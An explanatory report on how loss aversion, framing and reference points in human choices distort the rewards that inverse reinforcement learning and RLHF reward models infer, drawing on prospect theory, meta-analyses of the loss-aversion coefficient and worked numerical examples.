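# Loss aversion and reference dependence in reward inference: why the learned reward changes with the framing

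## What are reward inference, loss aversion and reference dependence?

Reward inference means using a person's behavior to estimate what they want. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or state a number for how much the person wants it. The evidence can be a driver's choice of roads, or a person's judgments about which of two replies is better. Engineers then use the estimated function to predict what the person will do, or as the goal of a machine that acts on the person's behalf.

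Any reward inference method needs an assumption about how people's wants turn into choices. The usual one comes from economics and says that people choose the option that is best on average, with some random error. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often depart from this assumption. They judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting level, called the reference point (reference dependence), and they give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size (loss aversion).

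Engineers infer rewards because they often cannot write them down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), contrasts chess, where the reward is easy to specify (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is not. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, is reward inference from observed behaviour in a sequence of decisions. Economists had already been doing something very similar for over a decade, which they called dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, whose engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported routes 16 to 24 percent better by their measure of quality.

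Imitation learning copies behaviour directly, which is simpler than inferring a reward function, but copied behaviour is of little use once circumstances change. A reward function should still hold, and using it in a new situation is called transfer. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the rate, so there is no direct record of what Danes would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same buyers would do under other rates. Those predictions are reliable only if the estimated preferences are accurate.

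### From choices to a reward function

Suppose an analyst wants to infer a reward function from the roads a delivery driver takes across a town. The analyst lists the states (where the driver is), the actions (which road to take) and the probability of each next state given the action, then tries a candidate reward function, such as −1 for each minute and −3 for each toll. Under that candidate, the value of a road is the reward on the road itself plus the expected reward of everything that follows, usually with later rewards discounted. A choice rule turns these values into probabilities of taking each road. The likelihood of the driver's behaviour under the candidate is the product of the probabilities of all the choices the driver made. The analyst repeats this for other candidates and keeps the one with the highest likelihood or, in Bayesian versions, keeps them all and weights each by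 its likelihood and its prior probability.

The choice rule has to allow for some randomness. A perfect maximiser never takes the second-best road, so a single odd detour would have probability zero and would rule out the true reward function along with the false ones. The standard rule is Boltzmann choice, in which an option's probability rises exponentially with its value:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / [sum of exp(β × V(b)) over every available option b]

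V(a) is the value of option a, and a higher β (beta) means less noise. Rawat and Rust describe two ways to derive this formula. In economics, it follows from assuming that the person has small, passing likes and dislikes that the analyst cannot see, and that these follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed. In machine learning, it follows from adding a bonus for varied choices. They note that it is unclear why a person would care about such a bonus, but both methods give the same probabilities.

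A higher β makes the driver more likely to take the better road. If one road is worth 3 to the driver and another 2, a driver with β = 1 takes the better road with probability e³ / (e³ + e²), or 0.73. The probability is 0.95 with β = 3, 0.55 with β = 0.2, and 0.5 with β = 0.

Reward inference runs this calculation backwards and loses some information. If the analyst sees the driver take one road 73 percent of the time, the formula implies only that β times the difference in value is 1. An analyst who assumes β = 1 will report a difference of 1, and one who assumes β = 2 will report a difference of one half. Adding 10 to the value of both roads doesn't change the probabilities either, so the analyst can recover only differences in value. The ambiguity is greater in sequential problems, where, as Rawat and Rust explain, families of reward functions predict the same behaviour in the environment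 the analyst observed but different behaviour once the environment changes.

Most current Bayesian IRL methods leave it to the designer to set β, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its experiments, run in small grid worlds, tested simulated experts at four levels of β, pairing each with learners that assumed each of those levels. Assuming slightly too much noise appeared to do less harm than assuming too little, though the effect also depended on how much data the learner had.

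When there are only two options, the Boltzmann rule shrinks to a formula that goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (r(a) − r(b)))]

Here r is the reward of each option. Chatbot developers rely on this version. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a neural network learns to score replies so that the formula makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to increase those scores, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The comparisons leave out information here too, so no unique set of scores fits them best unless the developer fixes the score of some reference reply.

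Developers typically hold β constant across all comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects that this treats every departure from the true reward as uniform random noise, while many human departures, including loss aversion, are systematic. Random errors average out with enough data, but systematic errors push in the same direction each time, so more data only make the learner more confident in a distorted reward.

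### Expected utility, the usual assumption

The Boltzmann rule needs a value V for each option, and options often have uncertain results. The usual choice for V is expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an option's final outcomes:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Each x is a final outcome, meaning the situation the person ends up in, and u gives its utility. Someone who has 1,000 dollars and considers a coin toss to win 200 or lose 100 is comparing a certain 1,000 with an even chance of 1,200 or 900. Describing the results as a win or a loss doesn't affect the comparison. The function u need not be a straight line. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person will turn down fair bets, so expected utility allows for caution about money. But it requires the person's choice to stay the same when the final outcomes are the same and only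 their description changes, which economists call description invariance.

The expected-utility assumption became standard for good reasons. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) sorts the arguments for it into two families. One starts from axioms that look like minimal conditions of rational choice, such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences satisfy a short list of such axioms chooses as though maximising expected utility. The other family appeals to practical benefits in the long run. The assumption is also convenient for IRL, because the value of an action today is an average over the values of the states it may lead to tomorrow, which is already an expected utility. None of these arguments shows that people do choose this way,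 and the paper itself concludes that they rarely do.

An expected-utility learner combines expected utility with random error. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), a study of robots that have to anticipate human partners, gives an example that such a learner cannot fit if it takes reward to be the number of dollars. People choose between a sure 100 dollars and an 80 percent chance of 130 dollars. The gamble is worth 104 dollars on average, but people tend to take the sure 100. The Boltzmann rule gives the gamble a probability of more than one half at every β above zero, and exactly one half at β = 0. Lowering β can weaken the predicted preference for the gamble but never reverse it. To fit what people do, the learner has to change something else, and in reward inference it changes the reward.

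### Prospect theory's value function

Prospect theory is a rival account of how people choose, and its authors meant it as a description, with no claim that people ought to choose this way. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed it after collecting choices that broke the rules of expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it into cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the version that most later work uses. The main change is in what carries value: a gain or a loss, where expected utility has a final state. The value of a change x from the reference point is

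v(x) = x^α when x is zero or more
v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α when x is below zero

The original formula has separate exponents for gains and losses, but the median estimate was 0.88 for both, so a single α is enough here. The median estimate of λ was 2.25. Tversky and Kahneman got these medians by fitting the function separately to the choices of each of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions at a computer comparing gambles with series of sure amounts. The sample was small and unusual, and later researchers have disagreed about how large loss aversion is.

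The reference point is where x equals zero. Consider two people who both end the day with 1,000 dollars, one having started with 900 and the other with 1,100. Under expected utility, their situations are equivalent. Under the value function, the first has a gain worth about 58 and the second a loss worth about −129. The formula does not specify where the reference point lies, and this is the least precise part of the theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, wrote that it is usually a state to which the person has adapted, but that social norms, expectations or hopes may set it instead. They describe a bettor at the race track who has lost 140 dollars and is considering a 10-dollar bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. Measured from the present moment, the bet offers a gain of 140 dollars or a loss of 10. Measured from the start of the day,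 it offers a chance to break even or to end with a loss of 150 dollars instead of 140. The bet is more tempting when measured from the start of the day, which fits the observation that long shots are most popular on the last race.

Loss aversion is the parameter λ, the ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on equal gains. It puts a kink in the curve at the reference point, where the slope becomes more than twice as steep for losses. The 1992 study also measured loss aversion more directly, by asking how large a prize would make a coin toss acceptable against a given loss. The median answer was 61 dollars for a loss of 25, 101 for a loss of 50, 202 for a loss of 100 and 280 for a loss of 150, or roughly two to one throughout. The fitted function requires a larger gain than the students did. With α at 0.88 and λ at 2.25, it takes a gain of about 250 to balance a loss of 100, even before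 accounting for any distortion of the probabilities. The published parameters therefore only approximate the choices of the 25 students.

The exponent α produces diminishing sensitivity. Because α is below 1, each additional dollar matters less the farther it is from the reference point. Going from a gain of 10 dollars to a gain of 20 adds about 6.4 units of value, while going from 110 to 120 adds about 5.0. Similarly, the second hundred dollars lost hurts less than the first, so a person facing a sure loss will often risk a larger one for a chance of losing nothing. The curve therefore encourages caution with gains and risk-taking with losses.

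Prospect theory also departs from expected utility through probability weighting, which is easy to confuse with loss aversion because both can make people look cautious. People overweight small chances and underweight moderate and large ones. With the 1992 median parameter for gains (0.61, compared with 0.69 for losses), a 5 percent chance counts as about 13 percent and a 95 percent chance as about 79 percent. Tversky and Kahneman note that going from a 99 percent chance to certainty matters more to people than going from 10 to 11 percent, which the economist Maurice Allais had shown in 1953. Probability weighting would remain even if λ were 1, so it is a separate source of error for a learner that assumes expected utility. This report focuses on the value function.

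### Framing: the disease problem

In the best-known demonstration of reference dependence, from their 1981 article, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Under Program B, there was a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of the students, 72 percent chose Program A and 28 percent chose Program B.

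A second group of 155 read the same story with different wording. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Under Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the certain option and 78 percent the gamble. Yet A and C are the same programme, with 200 people alive and 400 dead, and B and D are the same gamble. The wording about saving people is a gain frame, in which each outcome looks like a gain or no change. The wording about deaths is a loss frame, in which the worse outcome looks like a loss. Different people answered the two versions, so the 50-point shift is between groups and does not show that any one person contradicted themselves. The same reversal appeared among university faculty and physicians.

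Expected utility must rank the programmes the same way under both wordings, whatever utility u someone attaches to numbers of survivors, but the value function ranks them differently. Its parameters come from choices about money, so applying it to lives is only an illustration. In the gain frame, saving 200 people has a value of about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of about 93, so the sure programme ranks higher. In the loss frame, 400 deaths have a value of about −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of about −418, so the gamble ranks higher.

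Loss aversion plays no part in that reversal. In the loss frame, λ multiplies the values of both options, so any positive λ gives the same ranking. A shift of the reference point together with diminishing sensitivity is enough to produce the reversal, and Tversky and Kahneman add that the underweighting of moderate and high probabilities contributes to it. λ can change a ranking only when the choice sets gains against losses, so the disease problem isn't proof of loss aversion, though people often cite it as such.

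Another example from the same article does depend on loss aversion, and it involves no risk. When shops in the United States wanted to charge card users more than cash customers, credit-card industry representatives asked them to label the difference a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. The prices are the same under either label, but a discount makes the higher price the reference point, so paying by card means forgoing a gain. A surcharge makes the lower price the reference point, so paying by card means suffering a loss, which customers resist more.

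Prospect theory is easy to combine with the Boltzmann rule. Kwon and colleagues keep the exponential formula but replace expected reward with the value that prospect theory gives each option. This produces a simulated person who is noisy, loss-averse and sensitive to framing, and whose choices can be given to a standard reward learner. That learner assumes people choose by expected utility, with no reference point. Given the answers to the disease problem, it would infer a higher reward for the sure programme from one group's choices and for the gamble from the other's.

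## How large and how stable are these effects in people?

The further someone's lambda is from 1, the value at which losses and gains weigh the same, the more an expected-utility learner misinterprets their choices that trade gains against losses. Many economists still use Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median of 2.25 in their simulations. Researchers have since published hundreds of estimates, which range from 0.04 to above 23.

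### Two averages

The broadest attempt to pool these figures is *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which statistically combines 607 estimates from 150 articles. The articles were published between 1992 and 2017 in economics, psychology, neuroscience and several other fields. The mean loss-aversion coefficient was 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), reports that about 94 percent of the estimates were above 1.

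Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found a much lower mean of 1.31, with a confidence interval starting at 1.1. They used 19 estimates from 17 articles, all published experiments in which people chose among gambles that mix gains and losses.

The two teams worked differently, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart used only experiments whose original choices they could obtain, and they fitted one version of cumulative prospect theory to all of them. Brown and colleagues took the figures that each article reported, whatever model it used, and they included field data, surveys and television game shows. Estimates also depend heavily on whether an article reports a mean or a median, because a few people with enormous estimated lambdas pull up a group's mean but hardly move its median. In the 85 cases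 where an article gave Brown and colleagues both, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Their method gives less weight to imprecise estimates, which removes some of this inflation, though perhaps not all of it. Unpublished papers also reported lambdas about 0.27 lower than published ones, which suggests that journals favour high estimates, but the difference is too uncertain to prove it.

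Refitting one model to the raw choices avoids these reporting problems. But 17 articles is a small sample, and any flaw in the model affects every estimate.

The gap between 1.31 and 1.955 affects which bets a person would accept. Suppose value rises in a straight line on each side of the reference point and people give both outcomes of a coin toss equal weight. Someone with a lambda of 1.31 then needs a prize of 131 dollars to accept an even chance of losing 100, and someone with a lambda of 1.955 needs about 196. Only the person with the lower lambda would accept a toss to win 150 dollars or lose 100. Neumann and Böckenholt's 2014 meta-analysis of consumers' brand choices, which Brown and colleagues describe, found an average between these two, at 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model. All of these averages are above 1 and below 2.25.

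None of these estimates predicts the result of the next study well. Brown and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.74 between papers, and the features of study design they recorded explained only 14 percent of the variation between observations. Field experiments and samples of the general population tended to give higher lambdas than laboratory experiments and student samples. The choice of formula for the value function made little difference.

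### Does loss aversion depend on the setting?

Some critics doubt that loss aversion is a general feature of choice. The best-known statement of this view is a 2018 article by the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) summarises the critics' arguments. Inertia can explain much of the behaviour attributed to loss aversion, such as keeping what one already has. The evidence from risky bets may be better, but even there loss aversion appears mainly when the stakes are large enough to matter and when turning down the bet is not simply the status quo.

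Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, give an example of how much inertia might matter. When people were offered a gamble with an even chance of winning 2,000 dollars or losing 500, 45 percent said they would play. When people were asked to choose between the same gamble and a sure 0 dollars, 78 percent chose the gamble. The two questions have the same outcomes and, on any ordinary reading, the same reference point. Loss aversion alone also seems unlikely to explain so many refusals, because on a straight-line value function it would make someone turn down this gamble only if their lambda were above 4, which is far above the usual estimates. Some of the people who refused were probably reluctant to opt in to anything.

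The main reply to the critics is that loss aversion varies but does not vanish. In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) tested what strengthens or weakens it in five samples totaling 17,720 people. People with more knowledge and experience of a domain were less loss-averse. For instance, car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy were less loss-averse about fuel economy but not about comfort. Mrkva and colleagues take this as a sign that people work out their preferences on the spot when they know little about a subject. Yet they found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience.

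That result partly depends on how the experimenters presented the gambles. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) got the same result when they repeated the original procedure. In five further studies with 2,001 people, they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts. FORRT's online atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed in its *Moderating Loss Aversion* entry.

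Symmetry between the ranges of gains and losses matters because many standard experiments offer larger gains than losses. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, proposed that this asymmetry alone could produce a lambda near 2. They drew on decision by sampling, a theory that people judge an amount by its rank among similar amounts they have seen. If losses run up to 20 dollars and gains up to 40, a loss of 10 ranks halfway up the losses and a gain of 20 ranks halfway up the gains. The two should therefore feel equally large, which looks like a lambda of 2. An influential brain-imaging study in 2007 used these ranges and found a median lambda of 1.93.

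Walasek and Stewart tested the idea by changing the ranges. In the first experiment, 358 people recruited online each accepted or rejected 64 hypothetical coin tosses. For each person, Walasek and Stewart fitted a formula that predicts the chance of accepting from the size of the gain and the size of the loss, plus a constant for any general tendency to say yes or no. The ratio of the two weights gives lambda. They then repeated the experiment with new participants and ran a smaller laboratory version that paid out a tenth of the amounts. The median lambdas were:

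| Largest gain | Largest loss | First online experiment | Online repeat | Laboratory, real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | not run |
| 40 | 40 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

When gains and losses covered equal ranges, loss aversion disappeared online and was weak in the laboratory. When the losses ran higher than the gains, the typical person gave losses slightly less weight than gains. Widening the gap didn't always have the predicted effect. With gains up to 20 and losses up to 60, lambda was 1.01 rather than well below 1. *Losing my loss aversion* (2020), a separate study, found the same pattern. In its first session, median lambda was 1.54 and 1.34 in two groups who saw high gains and low losses, and 0.94 and 0.77 in two groups who saw low gains and high losses.

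André and de Langhe (2020) objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated lambda from different gambles in each condition, so the estimates weren't comparable. Using only the gambles that all conditions shared, they found no difference in lambda. Walasek and Stewart accept this point in their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, but answer that people were still much more likely to accept the same shared gamble in some conditions than in others. They can no longer say whether the ranges changed how people weigh losses or their general readiness to accept a bet, because a higher lambda and a general reluctance to bet lead to similar refusals in accept-or-reject choices.

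The reply also makes a much broader claim, that it is futile to estimate lambda from risky choices. Its analysis uses a large existing set of risky choices, randomly splitting each person's choices into two halves and estimating lambda from each. People who ranked as highly loss-averse on one half often ranked among the least loss-averse on the other. Random error in people's answers explained part of this, but the particular gambles in each half mattered more, because prospect theory is only approximately right and its errors differ from one set of gambles to another.

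The changed acceptance rates are a problem for a reward learner whatever mechanism causes them, because a person's answer to the same gamble, with the same final outcomes, depends on which other gambles they saw. Boltzmann choice over expected utilities cannot account for this dependence.

### People who are not loss-averse

Some people can have a lambda below 1 even when the average is above 1. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026, *Review of Economic Studies*) measured lambda for each person and classed those below 1 as gain-seeking, meaning that they weigh gains more than equal losses.

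In one experiment, 500 people at the University of California, San Diego, chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe at 30 different rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, such as 20 cents a row, and others were a coin toss with the same average, such as 10 or 30 cents. Campos-Mercade and colleagues assume that people compare what they earn with what they expected to earn. Under that assumption, the pay that drives a person's effort is

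average rate − 0.25 × (λ − 1) × spread between the two rates

For the coin toss between 10 and 30 cents, a person with a lambda of 2 works as though the rate were 15 cents, compared with 20 cents for a lambda of 1 and 22.5 cents for a lambda of 0.5. Loss-averse people therefore do less work when pay is uncertain, while gain-seeking people do more.

Of the 453 people whose choices allowed an estimate, 71 percent were classified as loss-averse and 29 percent as gain-seeking, with a median lambda of 1.66. In a second experiment, 1,024 people in Bonn rated an object on their desk against an alternative, and 76 percent were classified as loss-averse and 24 percent as gain-seeking. Based on choices between lotteries in the first experiment, 28 percent were gain-seeking.

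Individual estimates are noisy, so the 71–29 split is less certain than it looks. At the usual statistical threshold, 39 percent of the people in the transcription experiment were clearly loss-averse and 11 percent clearly gain-seeking. The other half could have been either. Still, people's lambdas helped predict how they responded to a different change in a later part of each experiment. In Bonn, that part used different objects. This is the best answer to the claim that estimating lambda is futile, although it shows only that the estimates carry information within one kind of task.

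A person's loss aversion coefficient (lambda) estimated from the lotteries was almost uncorrelated with their lambda from the transcription work (0.09), and it did not predict their later work choices. Earlier studies that compared risky with riskless measures found stronger correlations, from 0.3 to 0.6.

Student samples may also understate how common gain-seeking is. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite Chapman and colleagues (2024), who found that on average 22 percent of people were gain-seeking in earlier laboratory studies, but up to 59 percent were in the general population. This is hard to reconcile with the higher lambdas that Brown and colleagues found in general-population samples. The two studies use different measures, and it isn't clear which better describes the general population.

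### Where is the reference point?

Lambda only matters when something counts as a loss, and that depends on the reference point. Kwon and colleagues' robot study includes a choice between a sure 100 dollars and an 80 percent chance of 130 dollars. The table shows how the reference point affects this choice for someone with a lambda of 2, a straight-line value function and undistorted probabilities.

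| Reference point | The sure 100 is | The gamble is | Values (sure, gamble) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current wealth | a gain of 100 | an 80% chance of gaining 130 | 100, 104 | gamble |
| The sure option | no change | an 80% chance of gaining 30, a 20% chance of losing 100 | 0, −16 | sure 100 |
| A goal or expectation of 130 | a loss of 30 | a 20% chance of losing 130 | −60, −52 | gamble |

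If the reference point is current wealth, no outcome is a loss, so lambda has no effect. If it is the sure option, anyone with a lambda above 1.2 refuses the gamble. If it is a goal of 130, the sure 100 counts as a loss, and a loss-averse person gambles to avoid it.

Most researchers assume a reference point. Of the estimates that Brown and colleagues classified, 76 percent put it at zero, 12 percent at the status quo and 3 percent at expectations. Lambda did not differ much between these groups, but that does not show that any of the assumptions was right.

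Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, argue that when people choose between a sure option and a gamble, the sure option is their reference point. They estimate people's sensitivity to gains and losses from how people say they feel about the options and outcomes, whereas most theories infer it from choices. On this account, loss aversion and a pessimistic view of the odds predict who avoids risk. Mellers and Yin assume this reference point and do not test it against alternatives, so their work shows that the sure option is a workable candidate.

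Experiments have tested the role of expectations more directly. In the transcription experiment, Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered each person a 50 percent chance of being paid 20 cents a row. Otherwise the person would receive a flat payment of either 20 dollars or nothing, however much they worked. The 20 dollars was likely in one version and unlikely in the other. The chance of getting the 20 dollars should not affect effort if people maximise expected utility or compare their earnings with the status quo. But if they compare their earnings with what they expect, a likely 20 dollars makes low earnings feel like a loss, so loss-averse people work more. People chose roughly 26 percent more effort when the 20 dollars was likely, and the increase was larger for people with higher lambdas.

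The second experiment shows how individual differences can hide such an effect. Each person received an object and could keep it or swap it for another. Some faced a 50 percent chance of a forced swap whatever they chose, which changed what they could expect to take home. On average, this didn't change how many people chose to swap, so a researcher who assumed that everyone is loss-averse would have concluded that expectations don't matter. But when Campos-Mercade and colleagues separated people by lambda, they found that the chance of a forced swap made those with low lambdas less willing to swap and those with high lambdas more willing, as the theory predicts. They suggest that this mixing of opposite responses explains why earlier tests of expectations gave conflicting results.

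The theory doesn't fit perfectly. It predicts that gain-seeking people would transcribe less when the 20 dollars was likely, but on average they transcribed slightly more. In the swapping experiment, the response changed sign at a lambda of about 1.5, while the theory predicts 1. Lambda and the threat of a forced swap together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who swapped. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations are one of several influences, which may include the status quo.

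People also bring their own expectations to a choice. In *When a gain becomes a loss*, Trueblood and Sussman asked people to imagine having certain assets and debts, predict both a year ahead, and choose between two savings accounts. One paid a certain 2 percent interest. The other paid no interest but gave a 1 in 125 chance of a large prize, with the same average return. Most people predicted that their assets would grow. Someone who expects growth faster than 2 percent may see the certain interest as a shortfall and choose the prize account to try to avoid it. People generally preferred the certain interest, but they chose the prize account more often when their imagined assets were small, which is also when they predicted the fastest growth. A model that used people's predictions as reference points fitted the choices better than the alternative models. In a separate survey of 4,606 people,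 beliefs about future wealth were related to how people divided 1,000 dollars between a stock index and a safe bond. All these choices were hypothetical, and the survey shows only an association.

Goals can also serve as reference points. Trueblood and Sussman cite a 2018 study by Markle and colleagues in which marathon runners judged their finishing times against the times they had aimed for. Because each runner's target is personal, an observer who sees only the finishing time cannot tell whether the runner counts it as a gain or a loss.

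### Consequences for a modeller

The evidence doesn't support correcting a reward learner for loss aversion with either a fixed lambda of 2.25 or a fixed reference point at the status quo. A lambda of 2.25 is higher than every pooled average, and for gain-seeking people it moves the model in the wrong direction. Suppose a coin toss wins 120 dollars or loses 100. With a straight-line value function, a lambda of 2.25 gives the toss a value of −52.5, so the model predicts that people will refuse it. Someone with a lambda of 0.8 values it at +20 and accepts. Measuring each person's lambda with a short lottery questionnaire wouldn't solve this either, given how poorly the San Diego lottery results predicted the same people's working choices.

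Estimates of lambda and the reference point also depend on each other. Campos-Mercade and colleagues could infer lambda from transcription work only because they assumed that people compare their pay with what they expected. If people had compared it with zero, every rate of pay would have been a gain, and lambda would not have affected how much they worked. A modeller has to estimate lambda and the reference point together, for the particular person and setting, and allow for the possibility that several combinations fit the same choices.

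## What reward does an expected-utility learner infer from a loss-averse person?

In this example, a person gives losses twice the weight of gains (lambda is 2) and otherwise values every dollar equally, so winning 30 dollars has a value of 30 and losing 30 has a value of −60. The example leaves out diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting, so any error in the inferred reward comes from lambda and the reference point. It also assumes that the person's true reward is the number of dollars, and that the extra weight on losses distorts it. Some would dispute that assumption, but measuring the error requires a definition of the true reward, and dollars keep the arithmetic simple.

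### Sure amounts and a fixed reference point

The learner makes the smallest errors when outcomes are certain, the person makes one choice at a time and the reference point stays fixed. Suppose the person chooses between pairs of sure amounts, and the reference point is the money they have now. They prefer more money to less, whether that means a bigger gain or a smaller loss, so they rank the options by dollar amount.

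From a loss-averse person's choices, an expected-utility learner infers a larger reward gap between two losses than between two gains the same number of dollars apart. Suppose the person weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and follows a Boltzmann choice model with β = 0.05. They pick a gain of $30 over a gain of $10 about 73 percent of the time, and a loss of $10 over a loss of $30 about 88 percent of the time. Both pairs are $20 apart, but the person values the two losses 40 apart. A learner that assumes the correct β infers gaps of 20 and 40 from these percentages. After enough pairs, and with the current position set to zero, it infers rewards of −60, −20, 10 and 30 for losing $30, losing $10, gaining $10 and gaining $30.

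A machine that used these rewards to choose among sure amounts would never choose wrongly. The stretched scale matters when the machine judges a gamble. A coin toss that wins 15 dollars or loses 10 is worth 2.50 dollars on average, but under the inferred rewards it is worth −2.50, so the machine would decline it. The person would also decline it slightly more often than not. The learner therefore predicts the person's behavior correctly, but if the person wants dollars, it has inferred the wrong reward.

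### Rewards that add up over time

In a sequence of decisions, a person collects a reward at every step. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write down a loss-averse planner for this setting. An ordinary optimal planner gives each state s the value

V(s) = the maximum, over available actions, of the expected value of [r + γ × V(s′)]

where r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the state that the step leads to, and γ discounts the future. The loss-averse planner uses f(r) in place of r, where f changes each reward before the person adds it to the rest. For the person with a lambda of 2, f leaves gains alone and doubles losses.

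Suppose a delivery driver can take one of two routes. The first pays a bonus of 10 and then charges a toll of 6, for a total of 4. The second pays 1 at each of two steps, for a total of 2. The first route is better, but a loss-averse driver feels the toll as 12, values the first route at −2 and takes the second. Loss aversion reverses the driver's preference, although nothing is uncertain, because the driver counts each step as a separate gain or loss. A driver who judged only the total for the trip would see gains of 4 and 2 and take the first route.

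Chan and colleagues use a slightly different f. A gain of r becomes log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size becomes −c × log(1 + r), where c controls loss aversion. With c at 2, the driver again takes the second route. The driver also takes it with c at 1, where there is no loss aversion, because the logarithm shrinks the single bonus of 10 more than two rewards of 1. Diminishing sensitivity alone can therefore distort a plan.

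Chan and colleagues note that planning with f(r) in place of r is equivalent to solving the original problem with f(r) as the reward. So the loss-averse driver behaves exactly like an optimal driver whose true reward for a 6-dollar toll is −12. Uncertainty about where each action leads doesn't help a learner tell the two apart, because both drivers average over the same possibilities. Boltzmann noise doesn't help either, because it depends on the same values.

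An expected-utility learner that can assign any reward to any step will therefore find f(r), or something equivalent to it, and fit the driver's behaviour perfectly. More data from the same driver would only confirm the result. Engineers usually want this flexibility in a reward model, but a learner with a rigid reward function, such as one fixed number of units per dollar, would fit imperfectly and so give its designer some warning.

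How much a wrong reward matters depends on what it is used for. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that a wrong reward can still be good enough for a machine that only has to imitate the driver, but not for an analyst who needs the driver's true preferences, as in the Danish car tax example.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses mathematically how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard choice models before the inferred reward goes wrong. The loss-averse driver is an extreme case because the driver's behaviour is optimal for the wrong reward. It therefore fits the assumed model, and no test of fit can catch the error.

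### The same gamble in two frames

The perfect fit requires the reference point to stay fixed. Suppose a person with w dollars faces the same gamble in two forms. In the gain frame, they choose between a sure 100 dollars and a coin toss for 250 dollars or nothing. In the loss frame, they first receive 100 dollars and get used to having it, then choose whether to accept a coin toss that wins 150 dollars or loses 100.

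The final outcomes are identical. The cautious option leaves the person with w + 100, and the coin toss leaves them with w + 250 or w at even odds. On average the toss is worth 25 dollars more. In the gain frame, the reference point is w and nothing counts as a loss:

Coin toss: 0.5 × 250 + 0.5 × 0 = 125
Sure amount: 100

The toss is ahead by 25, so the person accepts it. In the loss frame, the reference point is w + 100:

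Coin toss: 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = 75 − 100 = −25
Refusing: 0

The toss now scores 25 less than the alternative, so the person refuses it. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) expected people to judge fairly small amounts this way, as changes in wealth rather than as total wealth.

No utility function over final wealth fits both choices. Refusing requires u(w + 100) to be greater than the average of u(w + 250) and u(w), and accepting requires it to be smaller. This is the first point at which the loss-averse person does something that an expected-utility maximiser could not.

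A learner that sees only one of the frames doesn't have this difficulty. From the gain frame alone, it infers that every dollar adds the same utility, which is correct, but only because that frame contains no losses. From the loss frame alone, it has to explain why the person turned down a bet worth 25 dollars on average. One utility function that explains this gives 2 units for each dollar up to w + 100 and 1 unit for each dollar after that, so that, counting from w, the cautious option is worth 200 units and the toss 175. An economist would read this function as ordinary risk aversion.

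Refusing the toss can be the best policy even for someone who cares only about dollars. Suppose the 100 dollars at stake is all the person has, and losing it would end their chances of making future profitable bets, which are worth another 100 dollars to them. If they accept the toss, they have a 50% chance of losing those bets. This costs them 50 dollars on average and turns an expected gain of 25 dollars into an expected loss of 25 dollars, which is the same value the loss-averse person assigns to the toss.

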